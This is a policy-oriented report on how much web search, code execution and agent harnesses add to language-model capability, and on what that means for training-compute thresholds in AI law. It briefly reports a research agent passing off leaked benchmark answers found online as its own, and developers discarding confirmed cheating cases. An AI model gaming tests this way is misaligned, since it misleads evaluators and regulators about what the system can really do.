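# Web search, coding environments and other deployment tools: what they add to AI capability and what this means for compute-based rules

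## Why do AI rules count training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Several AI laws use this total to single out powerful models. Developers whose models exceed a set amount, called a compute threshold, take on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 introduced a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws have since reused the figure.

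A trained model can do more with a search engine, documents, a place to run code, or software that keeps it working through a long task. These additions require no new training, so they don't raise the model's training compute. Whether this is a serious gap in the rules depends on how much these tools add to the model's capability and why regulators chose training compute.

### Models, systems and tool calls

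In the narrow sense, a model is just the trained network, a fixed arrangement of billions of numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly produces a likely next token. Training adjusts the parameters, and each later use of the model normally runs the same parameters on new input. The computation used in those later runs is called inference compute.

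Most people use an AI model only as part of a system, which combines the model with its instructions, its tools and the software around it. A tool is an outside program the model can call, such as a search engine or a program that executes code. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, connects the tools and manages the model's input. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, while other writers use the two words interchangeably. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that there is no common definition of the line between model and system. They count the parameters and source code as the model and everything beyond them as the system.

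A single tool call shows where that line runs in practice. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, uses a question about the weather:

1. The harness sends the model the user's question, "what is the weather in Paris?", along with a description of a tool called get_weather, which takes a location.
2. The model writes a request that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the location. So far this is only text in an agreed format.
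3. The harness reads the request, runs the weather program and gets back a result, say 25 degrees Celsius.
4. The harness puts the result into the model's input, after the question and the request, and runs the model again. The model continues from this longer input and writes that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." If the model writes another request instead of an answer, the harness runs that request too and returns the result. Web search works the same way, with web pages as the results. So does a coding environment, where the results are file contents, program output and error messages. With Anthropic's hosted search tool, one question from a user can trigger several searches before the model answers.

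Throughout the loop, only the input changes. The parameters are the same numbers at the end as at the start.

However, developers train models to use tools well, and that training takes compute. Anthropic reports optimizing its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with its own formats for file editing and shell commands, so that Claude calls those tools more reliably than equivalent custom ones. The training total therefore partly reflects a model's skill at calling tools, but not the search index, the weather service or the harness.

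### Estimating the number

For most language models, anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute on the back of an envelope. The method goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to shift each parameter to improve the prediction, and this costs roughly twice as much again. Two plus four makes six operations per parameter per token:

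$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. (In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones should count.)

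Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is 63% of the European threshold and about 6% of the American one. The developer would have to train the same network on almost 24 trillion tokens to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, and on about 240 trillion to reach $10^{26}$. Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has nearly six times as many parameters, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. That is above the European threshold and below the American one.

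European law still covers the 70-billion-parameter model. The European Commission treats $10^{23}$ FLOP as a sign that a language model is "general-purpose", and providers of general-purpose models of any size must supply documentation and have a copyright policy (with some exemptions for open-source releases). The model is not presumed to pose "systemic risk", so its provider avoids the duties to evaluate it, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

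Measurement error doesn't justify including it either. The guidelines also allow a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The example would take about 3.5 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, or ten weeks on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the true figure for the example were 1.4 times higher, it would be $8.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, still under the threshold.

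### Why compute says anything about capability

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly, following a power law, as parameters, data and compute grew. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by roughly 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

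Later statements of the law usually add a floor. In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives,

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A C^{-\alpha}$$

$L_{\infty}$ is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to data. Since $\alpha$ tends to be small for language models, very large increases in compute produce modest reductions in loss. Researchers found these regularities by measurement, and according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), neither the laws nor their exponents need be universal.

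The curve is useful to a regulator because it lets a developer predict, before a run starts, that ten times the compute should produce a better model. But no point on the curve, including $10^{25}$ FLOP, stands out as a natural threshold. With the 2020 exponent, raising the example model's training compute from $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP would lower its loss by about 2%. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies the exponent far beyond the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained. Wherever a threshold is set, models just below it will be much like models just above it.

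Regulators care about risk rather than loss. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. Some abilities appear to improve suddenly while loss falls gradually, and performance on a few tasks has got worse with scale, at least for a while. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

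More recent evidence further weakens the first links. Erben and colleagues report that compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks, and doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. That seems like a problem for rules aimed at a few specific dangerous tasks. Erben and colleagues also note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used around 20% of their compute for training after the main run and got disproportionately large gains in reasoning from it.

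### Why regulators chose it anyway

Heim and Koessler gave the fullest early defence of basing law on a proxy as crude as training compute. Most of their argument is about the practicalities of regulation.

The first reason is that developers can work out training compute before training begins. They know the size of the network and the amount of data while planning a run, and they have strong financial reasons to do the calculation in advance. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during the run itself, such as security against theft of the parameters. A capability test needs at least a partly trained model, and the number of users, another candidate measure, is only available after release. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know a run will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final training run starts.

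In principle, outsiders can also check a model's training compute. Companies that rent out computing power can see how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data, so a check need not expose trade secrets. Such checks don't seem to be an established practice. Erben and colleagues think that getting these records from cloud providers may take new legal frameworks or voluntary cooperation, and they expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without them.

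Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold catches well-funded companies and spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about 7 million dollars for a run of $10^{25}$ operations and 70 million for $10^{26}$. These estimates exclude staff and earlier experiments and rest on what they call a rather optimistic assumption about rental prices. At the same rate, the example model would cost about 4.4 million. Few companies can spend 70 million dollars on a run, but a good many can spend 7 million. Compute also keeps getting cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. The claim that few actors reach the threshold is therefore much stronger for the American threshold of $10^{26}$ than for the European one of $10^{25}$, and it weakens over time for both. Erben and colleagues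 recommended raising the European threshold to $10^{26}$, partly because the lower figure would capture too many models for the authorities to evaluate properly.

The remaining reasons are that compute is easy to calculate and hard to game. A company can tune a model to score lower on a benchmark without making it much less capable, but with a given design and training method, cutting compute makes the model worse. Better methods do deliver the same capability for less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress in the field rather than evasion. The European Commission gives similar reasons for using compute to help decide which models count as general-purpose. It considers a precise list of capabilities infeasible, whereas compute combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. It too calls compute an imperfect proxy, and leaves open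 a change of approach.

All of this supports a limited role for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler want to use them as an initial filter that picks out models for notification and closer study. Evaluations of what each model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. A crude measure is tolerable as a first filter, because if a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. It is more worrying if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, since nobody has to examine it.

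### What the number leaves out

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model publishes the parameters, and another firm downloads them and connects the model to a browser and a coding environment. The system can now read a page that went online this morning, run the programs it writes and use the error messages to fix them. The model still has 70 billion parameters and was trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute is still $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

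The extra compute the new system uses is inference compute. At two operations per parameter, the example model uses about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, or somewhat more when the input is very long. A task in which it processes a million tokens of web pages, code and error messages therefore takes about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. This is one 45-millionth of the training compute, so even if a law added a single task's inference compute to the total, the total would barely change.

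Heim and Koessler considered a version of this problem, mainly for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They accept that improvements after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities significantly, but recommend leaving them out of the count because re-measuring every modified version would be impractical. They say regulators should instead allow for such improvements when setting the threshold, and testers should apply them when evaluating a model.

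The advice to testers works only for models above the compute threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model is below it, so its training compute triggers no duty to evaluate it, with or without tools, though the European Commission can impose that duty by using its separate power to designate a model individually. Which models must be evaluated therefore depends mostly on where the threshold is set, and setting it sensibly requires some idea of how much a browser or a coding environment adds to a model's capability.

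## What does web search add to a model?

Search is one of the easier tools to evaluate, because testers can give a model the same questions with search on and then off. In recent tests, search raised scores by anywhere from two or three percentage points on some medical exams to about 40 points on questions about recent events. Search can also make a model's answers worse.

### How a search works

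*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a paper that introduced a test of the same name for AI systems that search the web, gives an example of a hard search question. The task is to name a software product with a security flaw. The clues include that the product's name comes from a term to do with labour, that its maker is Canadian, and that the maker's name contains a word for a nesting bird. (The answer is WorkTime.) A system would work on this in a loop:

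1. The model writes a query. It has to turn the clues into words that a useful page would contain, such as "work tracking software vulnerability Canada".
2. A search engine ranks the pages in its index against the query and returns the best matches, each with a link and a short snippet. The simplest engines count shared keywords. Others use a second model to convert the query and every page into lists of numbers, and return the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's.
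3. The model chooses a link, and the harness fetches the page.
4. The harness, or another model that it calls, picks out the passages that bear on the question and adds them to the model's input.
5. The model answers or writes another query, perhaps using a company name it has just read.

Retrieval from a firm's private documents follows the same steps as web search but uses a different index. Errors in the early steps are hard to repair later because the model can't use a page the search engine ranked too low or a sentence the summary left out.

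The *LiveBrowseComp* harness allowed up to ten results per query, and up to 250 steps and 256,000 input tokens per question. The token limit is about a quarter of the million-token task's total in the previous section, so the inference compute is again negligible compared with the example model's training compute.

### BrowseComp

OpenAI published BrowseComp, an earlier test of the same kind, in April 2025. To write each of its 1,266 questions, people started from a fact and added clues until the answer was hard to find but easy to check. Annotators for *LiveBrowseComp* solved only 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, even though they had to search for at least two hours before giving up.

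The best systems now score around 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.8%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and the top score on Steel.dev's leaderboard in October 2026 was 92.2%. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents. Most of these figures come from the developers themselves. Scores also depend on the search budget. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models, tested four models with four search providers and budgets of 1, 5 or 25 search turns, and Opus 5 achieved the best score (89.0%) with the largest budget.

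Part of a model's score on a search benchmark can come from memory rather than search. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on BrowseComp without tools and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 44.5% from memory alone, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4%. With tools, they scored a similar 73.0% and 69.8%. Search therefore added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek's, a difference that can't be seen on a leaderboard showing only the final scores.

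### What the model gains

The clearest gain from web search is access to facts newer than the model's training data. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on something published in the 90 days before the test was built, and the test excludes widely reported events. All eleven models tested scored below 2% without tools and between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) with them. The tools included a Python interpreter, but running code can't supply recent facts, so search probably accounts for nearly all of the gain. Even with tools, all eleven models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers found the two tests about equally hard.

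More training compute can't provide this gain. Even if a developer trained the example model on a hundred times as much old text, the model would have no information about events after the text ends.

Search also supplies rare facts that may well have been in the training data but that the model didn't retain. Even the best models recall facts unreliably. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the leading score on one test of recall and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) was 54, on a scale from −100 to +100. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured what search adds on medical questions, where recency should matter little. Tongyi Deep Research, an open system from Alibaba, scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.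 Larger models tend to retain more rare facts, so researchers can at least try to express this part of the gain as extra training compute, as they have done for WebGPT, an early OpenAI browsing model, and for models that retrieve text from a stored memory.

Third, web search gives a model evidence for checking its answers. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries started from something the model had written in its own reasoning. The model often guesses first and then searches for support. The paper treats this as a flaw in search tests because the tests then reward models for what they already knew. That's fair if the aim is to measure searching, but confirmation is still very useful to a user. MiniMax M2.5's 44.5% from memory is the share of questions on which one of four attempts was right, and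 a user with four different answers and no source wouldn't know which to believe.

It's hard to tell how much of a score comes from checking and how much from rare facts, because a search that confirms a good guess and one that supplies a missing fact each add one correct answer.

### Access and skill

Models can differ widely in how much they gain from the same search engine. *LiveBrowseComp* gave all eleven models the same harness, tools and limits, and none could answer many of its questions from memory, so the 15-point spread in their scores mostly reflects how well they searched. Models that knew more did not necessarily search better. Among the open-weight models, GLM 5.1 scored highest on BrowseComp (68.0%) and DeepSeek V3.2 lowest (51.4%), but on LiveBrowseComp's recent questions DeepSeek V3.2 scored 37.6% and GLM 5.1 scored 33.9%.

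Records of individual searches show that after a failed search, models often just reworded the same query. Even when a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

Developers can train a model to search better. Tongyi Deep Research began as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model that Alibaba then trained further for research tasks. Wang and colleagues tested the original model, the trained version with search off, and the trained version with search on:

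| Test | Original model | After training, search off | After training, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 83.6% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MedMCQA | 70.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exam questions) | 21.8% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 medical questions | 12.8% | 15.4% | 24.8% |

The extra training helped even without search. On MedQA, it accounts for 5.4 of the 7.7 points between the first and last columns. On the other three tests, turning search on helped more than the training did. The experiment did not test the original model with search on, so it doesn't show how much search helps a model without this training.

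Models far below the legal thresholds can achieve these gains. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. By the formula for training compute, a developer would have to train it on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach even the European threshold.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from subject experts. Many of the questions require difficult reasoning as well as facts, and tools help less on HLE than on BrowseComp.

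Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on *Humanity's Last Exam* without tools and 64.7% with them. According to an online summary of the test, the tools were web search, page fetching, code execution and a way for the model to call tools from inside its own programs. The harness also condensed the model's input every 50,000 tokens so that it could keep working for up to 3 million. The 7.9-point gain therefore can't be attributed to web search alone. Some of it may come from calculations that the model ran in code.

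R&D World gives pairs of scores for three more models, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives one for the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose parameters anyone can download:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
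| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by about two points without tools, but the two were level with tools. Figures from Tabbit, apparently for the later Claude Fable 5.1, show tools adding even less, raising the score from 60.9% to 65.0%. Stronger models seem to gain less from tools on this exam, although five or six models are too few to be sure.

The DeepSeek row is probably the most interesting for compute thresholds. With tools, this open-weight model scored about the same as Mythos 5 did without them, so on this one exam, tools made up a 16-point gap between the two models. The comparison is loose because each developer ran its own tests and DeepSeek didn't specify its tools. In the plainer *LiveBrowseComp* harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 45.9% on HLE with tools.

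Scores have since risen. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new top model, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives its HLE score with tools as 74.2%. That figure alone doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

### Benchmark answers found online

Some of the measured gain is spurious, because the answers to many public tests are on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) took 513 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and searched for the opening words of each. For 25.3% of them, the correct answer appeared in the search results. That figure overstates the problem, since a page about the right topic will often contain the answer, and finding such pages is a legitimate use of search. When much of the question's wording also had to appear, the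 share was 13.8%.

Wang and colleagues saw this happen in tests. In one case, Tongyi Deep Research found the exam question and its answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and gave that answer instead of following its own reasoning. The agent found leaked answers to about a quarter of the MedMCQA questions and got 95% of those questions right. If it would have scored 72.5% on them without search, matching its average with search off, the leaks account for about 5 of the 15 points that search added. On MedXpertQA, the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, yet search added 12 points, so most of that gain looks real.

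The paper estimates that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the HLE questions. I'd treat this number with caution. It matches the gap between the agent's overall HLE score (24.8%) and its score on questions where no suspicious site turned up (20.8%), and it assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can directly account for at most two percentage points.

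Commercial systems also encounter leaked test answers. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so leaked answers could have raised its score only slightly.

Developers try to keep leaked answers out of their own results. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known sources of HLE answers, had another model review every transcript, and marked confirmed cases of cheating as wrong. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the HLE score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector flagged three more cases. This small correction doesn't account for any leaks that both detectors missed.

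A system that answers a test question by finding the leaked answer online has shown little about how it would handle a new problem. But if the answer to a real user's question is already online, finding it does what the user wanted, and a regulator should count that as part of what the system can do.

### When search makes answers worse

Search results that look relevant but don't contain the answer can make a model much less accurate. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this on BrowseComp questions, using a fixed collection of documents. It removed every document that supported the right answer and left irrelevant pages and near misses. On average, the six models solved 26.1% of the questions with no tools, but only 6.2% when they searched this collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, so it missed many questions that it could have answered from memory.

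The paper attributes this to the near misses, which led models away from correct answers. Some models may also have declined to give an answer they couldn't confirm, which would be sensible in real use even though it counts as wrong on the test. The real web, however, usually has some evidence for a well-documented fact. Still, the experiment shows that models don't reliably fall back on what they learned in training when a search fails.

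*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models as customer-service agents at a simulated bank and varied the software around them. The agents had to follow a manual of forty short sections, largely based on EU rules on matters such as credit withdrawals and unauthorised payments. In one version, the model's input included the whole manual. In another, the model could reach the manual only through a search tool, which returned the two sections that shared the most keywords with the query. A case counted as correct if the agent took every required action and no forbidden one.

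Qwen3.8-flash-next did worst of the four models when it had to search for the policy, getting 82.1% of cases correct. It did best of the four, with 93.6%, when it had the full manual and a second copy of the model reviewed its actions. Part of that difference comes from the reviewer. With the manual but no reviewer, it got 89.7%, about 7.6 points more than with search, although this smaller difference isn't statistically reliable. DeepSeek V4 Flash, by contrast, improved from 84.6% to 89.7% when it had to search.

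Across the four models, agents broke the rules in 17.1% of the cases where the search tool returned no relevant section, compared with 10.3% where it did. Accuracy fell most in cases about customers in financial difficulty, from 100% with the manual in view to 84% when the agents had to search it. These were mid-sized models with their reasoning mode off, and the search tool was crude, so stronger systems may do better. The manual was only 1,746 words long, so any of the models could have read it in full.

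## What does a coding environment add to a model?

A coding environment gives a model few new facts, but on some tasks it helps far more than web search does. In one experiment, the ability to run code raised accuracy from 1% or less to more than 95%. In other experiments, tools made some models perform worse.

### What running code makes possible

Exact arithmetic is the simplest gain. To multiply 48,271 by 69,621 in text, a model has to get 25 single-digit products right, along with the carries and the final addition. In a coding environment, it can run `print(48271 * 69621)` and read the result, 3,360,675,291. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that language models are often good at proposing steps but unreliable at doing the arithmetic or logic themselves.

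Running code also exposes mistakes. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro designed a random-number generator in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The compiler, which turns the code into something that can run, rejected the first version because it used a construct the compiler didn't support. Gemini read the error message and rewrote that part, and the new version compiled. Tests can catch errors that a compiler misses. For example, a sorting program might compile but drop repeated numbers, and a test would reveal the error when the program turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

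Files let a model keep records of its work during a long task. When the task nears the model's input limit, the harness usually condenses the conversation into a summary, which loses detail. A model that has saved twelve proved lemmas to a file can open it after the summary and use them exactly as they were. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave models 341 long proof-writing tasks and counted how many they solved before the first summary. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 79 by that point and solved 180 in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 281, all without a summary. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the files from the benefit of working for longer.

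Finally, a program can operate other software. Suppose a user asks which of 200 customers have unpaid invoices. A model without code may have to call the billing tool 200 times and read every reply, but if it can run code, it can write a loop that makes the calls and prints only the names of customers who owe money. *E-Bench* (2026) compared models with and without code execution on tasks set in real products. On tasks where a model always chose to use code, it made far fewer tool calls, and its accuracy often improved. Anthropic and Cloudflare have reported that the same approach uses far fewer tokens, according to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026). A program like this can also send the 200 customers a reminder, so code lets a model take actions as well as give better answers.

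### One problem, in text and in code

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a task with a long chain of easy steps. Here is a small version that uses lamps and switches instead of algebra.

A machine has five lamps, A to E, and four switches. Each switch belongs to a pair of lamps, and it is active if it is on and both its lamps are lit. The machine outputs 1 if an odd number of switches are active and 0 if an even number are. Switch 1 belongs to A and B, switch 2 to B and C, and switch 3 to A and D. The problem is to find the lamps for switch 4 from two observations:

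| Observation | Switches on | Lamps lit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | B, C, E | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | A, C, E | 1 |

A model working in text could reason like this:

1. In observation 1, switch 1 is inactive because lamp A is dark, and switch 2 is active. The output is 0, so the number of active switches is even and switch 4 must be active too. Its lamps are therefore among B, C and E.
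2. In observation 2, switches 1 and 3 are inactive because lamps B and D are dark. The output is 1, so switch 4 must be active. Its lamps are among A, C and E.
3. Only C and E appear in both lists, so they are the answer.

With a coding environment, the model can write the same method as a program:

```python
pairs = {1: {"A", "B"}, 2: {"B", "C"}, 3: {"A", "D"}}
rows = [({1, 2}, {"B", "C", "E"}, 0),
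        ({1, 3}, {"A", "C", "E"}, 1)]
left = set("ABCDE")
for on, lit, output in rows:
    active = sum(pairs[s] <= lit for s in on)
    if (active + output) % 2 == 1:
        left &= lit
print(left)
```

The harness runs it and returns C and E. For a problem this small, the program is hardly worth the trouble.

The real task has 12 lamps, three lamps per switch, 32 observations and up to 255 known switches. The program stays the same except that its data are longer. But a model that works through the task in text has to make roughly 4,000 checks of the kind "is switch 1 active?", because about half of the known switches are on in each observation. These checks are no harder than the ones above, but a model that slips once per thousand checks has less than a 2% chance of finishing without a slip, though not every slip would spoil the answer.

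### Accuracy on long chains

Koplow and colleagues gave the task to two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with and without code execution. Guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts.

| Known switches | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
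| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Four more of Sol's requests failed because of overloaded servers. Counting them as wrong answers would lower its last score to 88%.)

Without code, both models often solved the short version, so they understood the problem. Their accuracy fell sharply as the chain grew, although every problem contained all the information needed.

That doesn't prove that running the code helped, because writing a program might itself lead a model to a better method, and each round of tool use gives it another chance to revise. Koplow and colleagues therefore ran a control on two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model first solved a problem with 31 known switches by writing and running a program. It then got observations for the next switch but could no longer run code, though its input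 still contained the full history, including the working program and its output. The 4-billion-parameter model got 0.2% of its first answers right and the 30-billion-parameter model 0.4%, about the same as guessing. After three rounds of revision, their scores were 0% and 0.4%.

So a good method and time to revise were not enough. Extra inference compute doesn't explain the gain either. At 31 known switches, code execution changed average token use by at most about 35%, and the larger model often used fewer tokens with code than without. However, the control covers only the small models, and a frontier model might do better at tracing a program by hand.

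*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and route-finding problems. It tested six mostly older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models got 17.2% of answers right when they reasoned in words, and 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked out its output without running it. When a computer ran the same programs, the figure was 48.8%. Writing the code made no measurable difference, but running it added 31 points. More than half of the answers were still wrong, presumably because many of the programs were, and running a program prevents mistakes in carrying out a method but doesn't correct the method itself.

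The small models' results with code are awkward for compute thresholds. At 127 known switches, the 30-billion-parameter model often found the answer by running only one program, while the two frontier models without code solved 3 in 100 problems. This small model is an updated version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model Tongyi Deep Research is built on, and its training compute is far below the European threshold. The 4-billion-parameter model could also solve these problems reliably, though it needed several rounds of running and fixing its code. This task is close to a best case for code, since a few lines solve it completely. Few real tasks would let a small model beat a frontier model by so much.

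### Taking tools away

Many useful tasks have no such short solution, and for these, feedback may matter more than calculation. AutoformBench tests this well. Its tasks come from 24 advanced mathematical sources. A model reads a proof written for humans and has to rewrite it in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every logical step. The model usually has to build many of the definitions and lemmas itself.

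Arnal and colleagues began by removing everything at once. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 with the full system and only 6 when it had to answer in one go. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 148 to 3. This comparison removes the tools and every chance to revise together, so it can't show which of them mattered. On a smaller set of 72 tasks, they kept the loop and removed only particular tools:

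| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
| No scratchpad for testing pieces of Lean code | 36 | 45 |
| No library search | 35 | 44 |
| No tool for compiling the whole proof | 24 | 39 |
| Neither scratchpad nor compiling tool | 1 | 4 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

The scratchpad and the compiling tool both return Lean's error messages. When the models had neither, they got no such feedback and solved almost nothing, even though they could still search the library, edit files and keep working on a budget of up to $200 per task.

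Removing just one tool hurt performance much less because the models found substitutes. On 26 of the 72 tasks, Sol used the scratchpad to recreate the missing compiling tool. When it lost library search, its median number of file reads rose from about 7 to 55 per run. An experiment that removes one tool at a time can therefore make every tool look unnecessary.

Lean is also unusually strict. It can reject an otherwise sound proof over one misnamed lemma, so a model that fails without error messages may still understand the mathematics. Error messages would probably help less on work where a nearly correct answer is good enough.

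Once a model had this feedback, the choice of harness made little difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 218 of the 341 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and 211 in the simple loop that Arnal and colleagues used for every model. Opus solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code and 13 only in the simple loop, a difference that could easily be chance. On 18 of those 20 tasks, it took the same mathematical approach in both harnesses but stopped before finishing in the simple loop. Persistence mattered more for some other models. The simple loop normally did not let a model give up before it had used a tenth of its budget, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 41 of its 179 tasks after being made to continue.

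Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization*, removed tools from a different kind of system. They trained two of Meta's Llama 3 models to optimize GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip, by making them faster without changing their results. One model had 8 billion parameters and the other had 70 billion, the same size as the running example. The models had six tools. One built the whole program with a proposed change, ran it, and reported how long it took and whether the results were still correct. The other five included tools for showing files, searching the code and reporting compiler diagnostics.

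Removing the benchmarking tool did by far the most damage. Without it, the models sometimes returned code that was wrong or didn't compile, whereas removing any other tool made little difference. In individual runs, the larger model often found a working improvement early, tried bolder changes that failed, and then went back to the earlier version. Without the benchmark, it can't tell which version to go back to, which may explain the damage. The training may exaggerate this result, because Nichols and colleagues varied which of the other tools were available but always included the benchmarking tool, so the models had never practised without it.

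### When tools lower scores

In the Verilog study, models often performed worse with tools. Yubeaton and colleagues tested seven models on circuit-design tasks. Without tools, a model received all the relevant files in its input and wrote its answer directly. With tools, it received only the task description and had to find and read the files with Linux commands, edit the design, and then compile and simulate it. For four of the models, they also tried a more structured set of instructions: read every file, write a plan, make the changes and check them before finishing.

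| Model | No tools | Tools | Tools and structured instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 42.4% | 47.6% |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 42.0% | 45.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 43.5% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| MiniMax | 23.9% | 23.6% | not tested |
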